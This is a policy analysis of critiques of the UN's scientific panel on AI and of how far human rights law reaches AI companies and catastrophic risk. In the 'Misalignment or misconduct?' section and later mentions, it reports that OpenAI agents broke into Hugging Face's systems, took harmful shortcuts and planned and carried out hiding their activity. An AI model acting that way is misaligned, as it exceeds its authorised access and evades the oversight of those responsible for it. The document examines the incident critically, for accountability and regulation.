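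A member's conflicts of interest can also involve governments. Digital Watch reports that Ukraine raised a possible conflict involving an expert Russia had nominated. Serving in a personal capacity frees members from formal instructions, but it does not protect them from pressure if their government controls their university's budget.

### The donors and the secretariat

Germany, Japan, Spain and the Omidyar Network Fund, which draws on technology wealth, have supported the Panel. Tucker and colleagues point out that the report names these donors but does not give the amounts, the conditions, or the split between money and in-kind help. Readers therefore cannot tell a donor that paid for a few flights from one that paid for half the staff. Naming the donors does little to meet the resolution's call for transparency about contributions.

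According to Ahmed, the UN has acknowledged "conflicts" of interest since the Panel's ties to funders of OpenAI and Anthropic became public. These ties do not show that anyone changed a finding, and Tucker and colleagues say that the missing details are not evidence of capture. Tech Policy Press, which published their article, disclosed that it had also received money from the Omidyar Network, yet it still ran criticism of a body that Omidyar supports.

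The zero draft named three UN bodies to support the Panel: the Office for Digital and Emerging Technologies, the telecommunications agency ITU, and UNESCO. Negotiators removed the names in June. Oweke says governments did not want to give the job to the digital office, because UN bodies compete for mandates and money and may give self-serving advice. But according to the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, that office now coordinates the Panel's secretariat, with members from ITU and UNESCO. This is close to what the negotiators removed, but the resolution allowed it because it left the arrangements to the Secretary-General.

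The Panel defends its independence by saying that the secretariat does not direct its scientific work and that the UN does not review or approve its findings. But the secretariat may give "substantive support" on request, while Oweke says that governments had envisaged only administrative and logistical help. UN staff helped draft a report that called a UN platform a promising place for talks. The Panel's members may well have reached that view unaided, but outsiders cannot tell whether they did.

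The head of the digital office, Amandeep Singh Gill, also promoted the report. In a United Nations press release, Gill described the realities it covers as "independently verified, and impossible to set aside". But the Panel had no formal outside review, and its members called the report preliminary. An official whose office supports the scientists should leave such promotion to others.

### Does the definition leave people out?

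Salvaggio traces the problem to how the Panel defines AI. In 2019 the OECD's definition referred to "human-defined objectives" and to systems "designed to operate" with some autonomy. The OECD dropped both phrases in 2023, and the EU restored only the second in its AI Act. The UN Panel uses neither phrase. It describes AI as "machine systems that, broadly speaking, perceive, learn and act", and adds that modern ones "learn from experience represented by data". Salvaggio argues that this wording hides the people who design and train the systems, and that governments may then overlook those people in their policies.

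Lawmakers can assign responsibility even though the Panel's definition leaves out the people. The EU's definition also omits who sets a system's objectives, yet the AI Act imposes duties on companies that develop and use AI. Elsewhere in its report, the Panel says that companies in the United States and China develop almost all leading general-purpose models. Salvaggio quotes with approval the Panel's finding that "the primary drivers of harm are design and deployment decisions".

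Salvaggio partly blames the wording on co-chair Yoshua Bengio's concern with existential risk. That explanation is less convincing, because the OECD had removed "human-defined" before the Panel existed. The removal also makes technical sense, since a trained model can pursue an objective that nobody wrote down.

The objection to the word "experience" is better. Companies choose what a model learns from, often using the work of people who had no say in it. A reader who imagines a machine gaining experience may not think to ask who selected the data.

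### Misalignment or misconduct?

The September brief drew a sharper version of the same criticism. Tucker, Dignum and Ericson (2026) argue in *The UN's AI Panel Sees Misalignment. We See Corporate (Mis)Behavior* that the Panel treated a company's failure as a technical mystery. They say the OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face did what their developer had built them to do. The agents had a fixed goal, no legitimate way to reach it and weak rules, so it was logical for them to take harmful shortcuts. The critics say that established corporate liability rules would deal with this, and that the Panel's focus on the agents shifts blame away from the people who deployed them.

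The brief contains a partial answer, which the critics quote. The Panel explains that words like "goal" and "cheat" are shorthand for behaviour, and that this behaviour results from "deliberate corporate choices about training, evaluation and deployment". It describes civil liability as "one established way to place some costs of unsafe activity on those responsible". It then lists the difficulties with liability, including proving what caused a loss, deciding what counts as reasonable care, and covering losses too large for one firm.

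The Panel therefore did consider responsibility, although the critics can fairly say it gave the subject too little weight. The two explanations are also compatible, because a court deciding whether OpenAI had taken reasonable care would want to know why its agents behaved as they did and whether anyone could have predicted it.

Liability works best when a known company harms a known victim who can afford a lawyer, as in the Hugging Face case, and less well for a catastrophe. Suppose a company worth $100 billion runs a yearly risk of 1 in 1,000 of causing $1 trillion in damage. The expected damage is $1 billion a year, but the company can lose at most its $100 billion, so its own expected loss is $100 million a year. Fear of lawsuits would give it a reason to spend only a tenth as much on prevention as the danger would justify.

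The critics are right about some of the language. The Panel writes that agents "willingly took the risk" of losing their reward for the sake of the group, which attributes a motive despite the disclaimer. The Panel's account would be clearer if it reported what the agents did and quoted what they wrote separately. But if an agent writes a plan to hide its activity and then hides it, the plan is useful evidence for investigators even if the model has nothing like a human intention.

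Tucker and his co-authors also ask why the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI began with this incident. The web page for the Panel's *Thematic Brief on AI Agents, Misalignment and the Risk of Losing Human Control* calls the incident "one of the clearest real-world warnings yet". It was also unusually well documented. These are sensible reasons, but they would be more persuasive if the Panel had already published its criteria for choosing subjects.

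The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI also looks for fixes outside the model. In its *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026), Panel member Qinghua Lu calls for safeguards that cover "both the AI itself and the system around it". The surrounding system would include the network controls and human supervision that the critics say were missing.

### Changes that would answer the critics

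In July, Tucker and colleagues proposed several of the changes below, including public declarations, pooled funding and a conflict-of-interest committee. The limit on industry experts in each working group comes from the Oxford proposal.

| Charge | Change that would answer it | Likely cost |
|---|---|---|
| Company scientists shape findings | Publish members' interests, let a committee decide who steps aside, and limit industry experts in each group | Some well-informed people may refuse to serve |
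| Donors may buy influence | Publish amounts and conditions, and pool the money | Donors who want credit may give less |
| UN staff may steer the text | Name the staff who drafted each chapter, and separate the secretariat from the digital office | New staff and some delay |
| The Panel smooths over disagreement | Publish the main positions and how many members held each | Governments may quote whichever view suits them |
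| The definition omits developers | Add who sets the objectives, chooses the data and releases the system | A few sentences |
| The brief lets companies off lightly | Describe company decisions and legal duties beside the agents' behaviour, and have outside lawyers and security engineers review the draft | Perhaps two weeks |
| Governments have too little say | Invite questions from governments, and publish their comments on drafts with the Panel's replies | More work for unpaid members |

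The Panel could make most of these changes without asking the General Assembly, although the UN and its donors control the money and the secretariat. Publishing members' interests should come first, because it takes little effort and the UN already has the information. Tucker and colleagues also want records of the Panel's deliberations. These records should leave out names, since a member from a repressive country may not dare to criticise state surveillance on the record.

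Letting governments comment would give developing countries back some of what they lost in June 2025. The Panel's members would still make the final decision, so no government could block a finding. The Panel already seems able to respond to requests. In February China urged it to treat capacity-building as a "core issue", and the Panel's second brief was about AI capacity. However, other countries wanted this too, and China's request may have made no difference.

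Better procedures would probably not win over the United States, which objects to the UN having such a panel at all. They could still matter to the many governments that voted for the Panel and have not yet decided how much to rely on it.

### What would count as being heeded?

A government heeds the Panel when a finding leads it to do something it would not otherwise have done. Welcoming a report or quoting it in a speech is not enough. The most convincing evidence would be a government acting on a finding it found inconvenient. For example, if a country with a large AI industry required outside safety tests because of the July report, despite its companies' objections, that would be much stronger evidence than a country with no AI companies doing the same.

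For governments that mostly buy AI, the evidence would be in contracts. A health ministry that followed the November brief would test a system in its own languages before paying for it, and would sometimes reject the cheapest bid because of the results. Researchers could compare tenders from before and after the brief and ask officials where the testing requirement came from. They would need to check for other causes, since a ministry might have copied the idea from a neighbouring country or a development bank.

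Diplomats could also use the Panel's work without crediting it. If American and Chinese officials adopted its definition of loss of control for their incident channel, the Panel would have influenced the two governments that matter most for frontier AI, even though one of them voted against appointing its members.

The General Assembly's decision on whether to renew the Panel will be harder to interpret. Governments might renew it because they use its reports or because the reports have never caused them any trouble. It would help to know whether governments had asked the co-chairs for particular briefs, and what they did with those briefs.

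## Can human rights law bind AI companies and cover catastrophic harm?

No rule requires governments to act on the UN Panel's warnings, but a government that does nothing after the Panel warns of a danger to people's lives may be violating human rights law. This has limited effect because human rights treaties bind states, while private companies build nearly all frontier AI. Courts also mostly hear from people who have already suffered harm, and the worst harms from AI have not happened and may never happen.

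### The state's duty to protect

The UN Human Rights Committee's *General comment No. 36* gives the most detailed account of what states owe people whose lives are endangered by private companies. The Committee adopted it in 2018 to explain the right to life in the Covenant on Civil and Political Rights. States must take reasonable steps against foreseeable threats to life from private individuals and businesses, as long as those steps do not place a disproportionate burden on the state. The Committee mentions transport companies, hospitals and security firms as businesses that need continuous supervision, and nothing in its reasoning would exclude AI developers.

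Whether a government meets this duty depends more on its efforts than on the results. If a chatbot encourages suicidal teenagers to harm themselves, a government that had studied the danger and required sensible safeguards would not violate the right to life merely because one teenager died. But a government might violate that right by ignoring repeated warnings, even if nobody died, because the Committee says that failing to deal with a life-threatening situation can be enough.

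The Committee also expects states to regulate companies whose activities have a "direct and reasonably foreseeable impact" on the lives of people abroad. On that reading, the United States owes some protection to Kenyans whom an American model endangers. But the Committee's general comments are not binding, and the United States has long maintained that the Covenant protects only people both in its territory and subject to its jurisdiction. China has never ratified this Covenant.

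### What the Guiding Principles ask of companies

The UN Guiding Principles on Business and Human Rights address companies directly. The political scientist John Ruggie wrote the 31 principles, which cover the state's duty to protect rights, companies' responsibility to respect them, and victims' access to a remedy. A company should publish a commitment to human rights, carry out due diligence, and help to repair any harm it causes or contributes to. These responsibilities apply to companies of every size, even where national law requires less.

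How much a company should do depends on its connection to the harm. A company that rejects job applicants with a biased model causes discrimination, so it should stop and compensate the applicants. A developer that sells face recognition to a police force it knows is persecuting a minority contributes to the persecution. If a reseller supplies the police without the developer's knowledge, the developer should use whatever influence it has, such as by threatening to cut off the reseller. A developer that lets anyone download its model gives up most of this influence, so it has to do nearly all its due diligence before release.

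The Guiding Principles do not bind companies because the Human Rights Council, which endorsed them, cannot make law. Ruggie also stated in the text that they create no new obligations under international law. In 2003, a group of UN experts had drafted norms that placed duties directly on companies. Business groups and many governments objected, and the UN's human rights commission declared the next year that the draft had no legal standing. Governments began negotiating a binding treaty on business and human rights in 2014 but had not finished it more than ten years later.

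National courts can give the Guiding Principles some legal force. In 2021 a Dutch court used them to interpret Dutch negligence law and ordered Shell to cut its carbon emissions by 45 per cent by 2030. An appeal court overturned the order in 2024 because it could not determine the right percentage for a single company. It still accepted that Shell has a duty to limit its emissions and that human rights help define that duty. A Dutch court could reason the same way about an AI developer, but it would have even more trouble deciding how safe a model has to be.

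### Laws that make due diligence compulsory

France has required its largest companies to carry out human rights due diligence since 2017. The EU adopted a similar directive for all its members in 2024, but weakened it before any company had to comply. The European Commission proposed the changes in February 2025, and the EU postponed the first deadlines that April (White & Case, *Simplified, not abandoned*). The main amendments, which lowered fines and reduced liability, entered into force on 18 March 2026 (Exten-Wright, 2026, *EU Council approves Omnibus I Directive*). The National Law Review gives the new size thresholds, and Latham & Watkins' *EU Sustainability Omnibus Published in the Official Journal* (2026) gives the new deadline for national laws.

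| | Directive of 2024 | After the 2026 changes |
|---|---|---|
| EU companies covered | Over 1,000 employees and €450 million in turnover | Over 5,000 employees and €1.5 billion in turnover |
| Foreign companies covered | Over €450 million in turnover in the EU | Over €1.5 billion in turnover in the EU |
| Victims' right to sue | A common EU rule | Each country decides |
| Cap on fines | At least 5% of worldwide turnover | 3% of worldwide turnover |
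| Deadline for national laws | July 2026 | July 2028 |
| First companies must comply | July 2027 | July 2029 |

The Business & Human Rights Resource Centre, which campaigns for corporate accountability, calls this a "massive rollback" but still considers the directive a landmark. Its significance for AI is modest, because Google and Microsoft are large enough to be covered but Mistral, France's leading developer, is far below the 5,000-employee threshold.

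The directive also generally excludes what customers do with a company's product. It covers the company's own operations, its suppliers and some of its distribution. Google, for example, would have to check how a contractor in Nairobi treated the workers who label its training data, but not whether a police force was using the finished model to track protesters. The AI Act covers some customer uses, but only within the EU.

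### The Council of Europe's convention

The Council of Europe's framework convention on AI is the first treaty meant to hold AI to human rights standards. It opened for signature in Vilnius on 5 September 2024. It does not create new rights, but requires governments to apply existing ones to AI. These are the most important duties in the text published by the Council of Europe (2024):

- **Articles 4 to 13** require measures to keep AI consistent with human rights and democracy, and set out principles such as transparency, accountability, equality and privacy.
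- **Articles 14 and 15** require a way for people to complain, and enough information for them to contest a decision that relied on AI. People whom the Dutch SyRI system flagged had neither.
- **Article 16** requires governments to keep assessing and reducing risks, taking account of both severity and probability. They must consider whether some uses need a ban, but they don't have to ban any.
- **Articles 23 to 26** set up a conference of the member governments, which must each report to it within two years of joining and then periodically. Each government must also have an independent body at home to oversee compliance.
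- **Article 29** leaves governments to settle disputes by negotiation or other peaceful means. The convention has no court of its own, and individuals can't complain to the conference.

Article 3 determines how far the convention's obligations extend to companies. The convention applies in full to public authorities and to companies acting on their behalf, such as a contractor that runs a benefits system. For all other companies, a government must "address" the risks, but it can choose between applying the convention's principles and taking "other appropriate measures". The Council of Europe's explanatory report (2024) says these may include voluntary measures. A government could therefore argue that a code of conduct written by AI companies was enough.

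The first draft of the Council of Europe's AI convention was much stronger. Stoyanova (2025), in *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence*, shows that the June 2022 text covered AI activities by both public and private actors and gave individuals specific rights, such as having a person review a decision. Negotiators removed both features in July 2023. Campaigners blamed the United States and other non-members for weakening the text, but outsiders cannot confirm this because the governments' positions are confidential.

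Stoyanova argues that general wording does not necessarily weaken states' obligations, because human rights law still requires them to protect people from companies. Opinio Juris' *Understanding the Scope of the Council of Europe Framework Convention on AI* (2024) raises the concern that the lack of clarity undermines the whole treaty, because private companies develop so much AI. Stoyanova's argument works well in Europe, where the European Court of Human Rights can enforce the duty to protect, but less well in the United States, Canada and Japan, which are outside the court's jurisdiction.

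Governments don't have to apply the convention to activities that protect their national security, and defence is outside it. National security activities must still comply with other human rights law, and the explanatory report keeps ordinary policing within the convention unless national security is at stake, so Opinio Juris goes a little too far in calling the security clause a "blanket exemption". But a government that wants to hide a surveillance system will probably claim that national security is at stake.

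The research exemption may matter more for frontier AI. The convention does not cover systems that are still in development and not yet available for use, unless testing them could interfere with human rights. That exception would probably apply to the OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face, since they got into other people's systems during training and testing. However, a company could develop a dangerous model for months and argue that the convention did not apply until something went wrong.

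None of these duties binds anyone yet. The Dutch Treaty Database's *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence and Human Rights* listed 21 signatories on 23 October 2026, including the United States, Britain, Canada, Japan and the EU. Only the EU had ratified the convention, in May. The convention enters into force at least three months after five ratifications, at least three of them by Council of Europe members, so it could not take effect before February 2027. China has not signed, and could join later only if every party agreed to invite it.

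Governments' declarations so far suggest that the convention will change little for companies in the EU, because the EU will apply it to them through the AI Act, which they already have to follow. Norway has promised to apply the convention's principles to companies, and Ukraine has chosen "other appropriate measures".

### From the right to life to catastrophic risk

The legal argument for covering catastrophic AI risk is that the duty to protect requires states to take reasonable precautions against foreseeable threats to life. AI developers and the UN Panel have both warned that advanced AI could endanger lives, so the threat is foreseeable. A state where one of these developers operates must therefore take precautions such as requiring safety tests and stopping the release of a model that fails them.

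The Human Rights Committee has already applied this kind of reasoning to other large hazards. It says that states should, where necessary, have contingency plans for radioactive accidents and for "massive cyberattacks" that disrupt essential services, and that they must prevent private groups from acquiring weapons of mass destruction. A government would have trouble reconciling that position with letting a company publish a model known to help amateurs make biological weapons.

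Courts have also held states responsible for ignoring warnings. In 1993 methane exploded at a rubbish tip in Istanbul and killed 39 people living nearby. Experts had warned the authorities about the gas two years earlier. The European Court of Human Rights ruled in 2004 that Türkiye had violated the right to life by failing to act on what it knew. If the UN Panel described a specific danger from an AI model, a government would find it much harder to claim that nobody could have foreseen the harm.

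Climate change offers the closest precedent for a worldwide threat. In *Obligations of States in respect of Climate Change* (2025), the International Court of Justice unanimously advised that states must use due diligence to prevent significant harm to the climate. States may not use a lack of absolute scientific certainty as an excuse for inaction, according to *Climate*, a summary by the UN's information centre for Western Europe (UNRIC). The law firm Hausfeld writes in *The ICJ Advisory Opinion* that private emissions do not count as the state's own conduct, but a state can be responsible for failing to regulate them. In *The ICJ Advisory Opinion on Climate Change*, Savaresi and McVey (2025) therefore expect the opinion, although addressed to states, to have far-reaching consequences for the regulation of companies.

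In 2001 the International Law Commission, a UN body of legal experts, drafted a less well-known text that fits AI even better. Its articles on preventing harm across borders from hazardous activities define risk to include "a low probability of causing disastrous transboundary harm". The articles are not a treaty, and they cover only harm from an activity's physical consequences, so they would fit an AI-designed virus much better than AI propaganda.

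### Where the argument gets difficult

Climate change is an easier case for courts than loss of control over AI, because scientists agree on what causes climate change and can measure the damage. A court ruling on loss of control would hear from experts who disagree about whether it could happen. The UN Panel declined to estimate how likely severe loss of control is.

Judges have been unsympathetic to claims about catastrophic risk. In 1995 two residents of Tahiti complained to the Human Rights Committee that French nuclear tests in the Pacific threatened their lives, partly by making a catastrophic accident more likely. The Committee rejected the complaint because scientists disagreed about the danger and the two had not shown that they were victims. A German woman later asked her country's constitutional court to order the government to act against experiments at CERN's particle collider,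 which she feared would create a black hole that destroyed the Earth. In 2010 the court ruled that she still had to give a coherent account of how the disaster could happen, however large it might be.

The requirement in the collider case is sensible, since anyone can imagine a catastrophe. Claims about some AI risks could probably meet it. Experiments can test whether a model helps people make a pathogen, and the OpenAI incident showed agents breaking out of a company's systems. It would be much harder to give a court a convincing account of how a future model would take over a country.

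Claimants would also have trouble showing a serious personal risk when the danger is spread across many people. Suppose a model has a 1 per cent chance of causing an attack that kills a million people somewhere in the world. The expected toll is 10,000 deaths, which would justify expensive precautions. But if the danger is spread evenly over 8.2 billion people, each person's chance of dying is about 1 in 820,000. A court that assessed each claimant's risk separately would find that none of them met the test.

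The European Court of Human Rights partly solved this problem in April 2024, in a case brought by older Swiss women over climate change. It held that four individual women were not sufficiently affected to count as victims, but it let their association sue on its members' behalf. The association won under the right to private and family life, and the court did not rule separately on the right to life. The court presented this wider access for associations as specific to climate change, so applicants in an AI case would have to persuade it to extend that access.

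The same judgment eased the problem of causation. The women had to show only that reasonable measures would have had a real prospect of reducing the harm, not that Swiss emissions had caused their heatstroke. Foster (2025) finds that the International Court of Justice also outlined a way to establish causation, and Hausfeld notes that a state can't escape responsibility because other states contributed too. These rulings would help if several countries had failed to regulate the developers of a dangerous model, but would help less if investigators couldn't tell which model an attacker used.

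Future people are harder to protect because someone who does not exist yet cannot file a complaint, even though the Human Rights Committee has said that climate change threatens the right to life of future generations. People can sue on their own behalf only over harm expected within their lifetimes, so a teenager today could sue over harm expected in 2060 but not in 2200. Many people worry about human extinction mainly because of the generations that would never exist, a loss that human rights law barely addresses.

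Human rights law has trouble reaching across borders, even for people alive today. On the day of the Swiss judgment, the European Court rejected a case that six young Portuguese people had brought against Portugal and 32 other countries. It held that a state does not owe human rights duties to people abroad merely because its emissions affect them. The usual test for duties abroad is whether the state controls the person concerned. Northeastern University School of Law's *UN Human Rights Committee Clarifies, Expands Guidance on Right to Life* (2018) notes that the Human Rights Committee's broader view arguably expands this test. The Committee's view makes more sense for AI, because people in nearly every country use models that come from two countries.

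Finally, courts usually order compensation, which is useless after a catastrophe. They can issue emergency orders to prevent irreparable harm, but these normally require an imminent danger that the claimant can describe. In 2008 the European Court of Human Rights refused to issue such an order against the CERN collider.

### One dangerous model, two legal routes

Imagine that a Dutch company plans to release a model next month for anyone to download. Its own tests suggest that the model would help an untrained person make a dangerous virus. Independent experts estimate a 1 per cent chance of an attack that kills a million people, the same as in the example above. An employee leaks the tests to a campaign group, which wants to stop the release.

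The group could act against the company. The Guiding Principles clearly require the company to hold the model back, but the group cannot enforce them. The EU's due diligence directive would not help, because no company has to comply until 2029, this one may be too small, and an attacker's use of the model probably falls outside it. The convention is not in force, so the remaining options are the AI Act and a negligence claim in a Dutch court. Under the AI Act, the European Commission can demand that the developer of a model with systemic risk reduce that risk. In a negligence case, the court could order the company to wait. The Shell case suggests that judges would take the human rights argument seriously, and the company's own test results would be strong evidence.

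The group could also sue the Dutch government for failing to protect the right to life. In 2019 the country's highest court relied partly on that right when it ordered the government to cut greenhouse gas emissions. Like the SyRI claimants, the group could sue in the general interest, without finding a victim. But the government could reply that the EU already regulates such models. An ordinary case would also take far too long to stop a release next month, and no judge can get the model back once people have downloaded it.

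Human rights law would therefore be most useful here in supporting an urgent claim against the company. The claim would have almost no chance without the leak, because the group would have no evidence.

If the company were in California, both routes would be much weaker. The Dutch group could not take the United States to the European Court. It could not complain to the Human Rights Committee either, because the United States has not accepted that procedure. American courts would not enforce the Covenant directly, since the Senate ratified it on condition that it would not create rights people could sue over. The European Commission could keep the model off the EU market, but that would not stop someone elsewhere from downloading it and making the virus.

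### Which harms the law reaches, and what would change that

Human rights law works well against harms with a known victim and a responsible government, such as discrimination in welfare decisions, unlawful surveillance, or deaths in a public hospital that ignored warnings about its software. It is moderately useful against a private company's dangerous product if the company is in a country with strong courts and the evidence is specific. It is weak against disasters that experts dispute, models from countries that do not accept international complaints, and the loss of future generations. Safety treaties would suit those dangers better because they can require tests before anyone is harmed.

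The most promising change would be an advisory opinion on AI from the International Court of Justice. The General Assembly can request one without American or Chinese consent, as it did for climate change in March 2023. According to Gilbert + Tobin's *A landmark climate verdict*, the Court considers that states owe the duty to prevent serious cross-border harm to the climate to the international community as a whole. If the judges said the same about dangerous AI, and accepted that the duty covers even a small chance of disaster, any government could accuse another of neglecting it. The opinion would not be binding, and the climate opinion took more than two years. It is also unclear whether a majority of the General Assembly would request one. EJIL: Talk! found that governments' statements at the Global Dialogue said very little about where to deal with AI as a risk to peace or security.

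If the European Court of Human Rights let an association challenge a government's failure to regulate a frontier developer, that single judgment would give all 46 members of the Council of Europe reason to review their laws. The claimants would need a strong case, probably one about biological weapons, because a defeat like the one over French nuclear tests could discourage other claimants for years.

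The convention should also require governments to apply its principles to all companies, and it should cover powerful models that developers have not yet released. Amending the text would need every party's acceptance, so a separate protocol for willing governments is more realistic. Without the United States and China, the protocol would still not cover most of the important AI companies.
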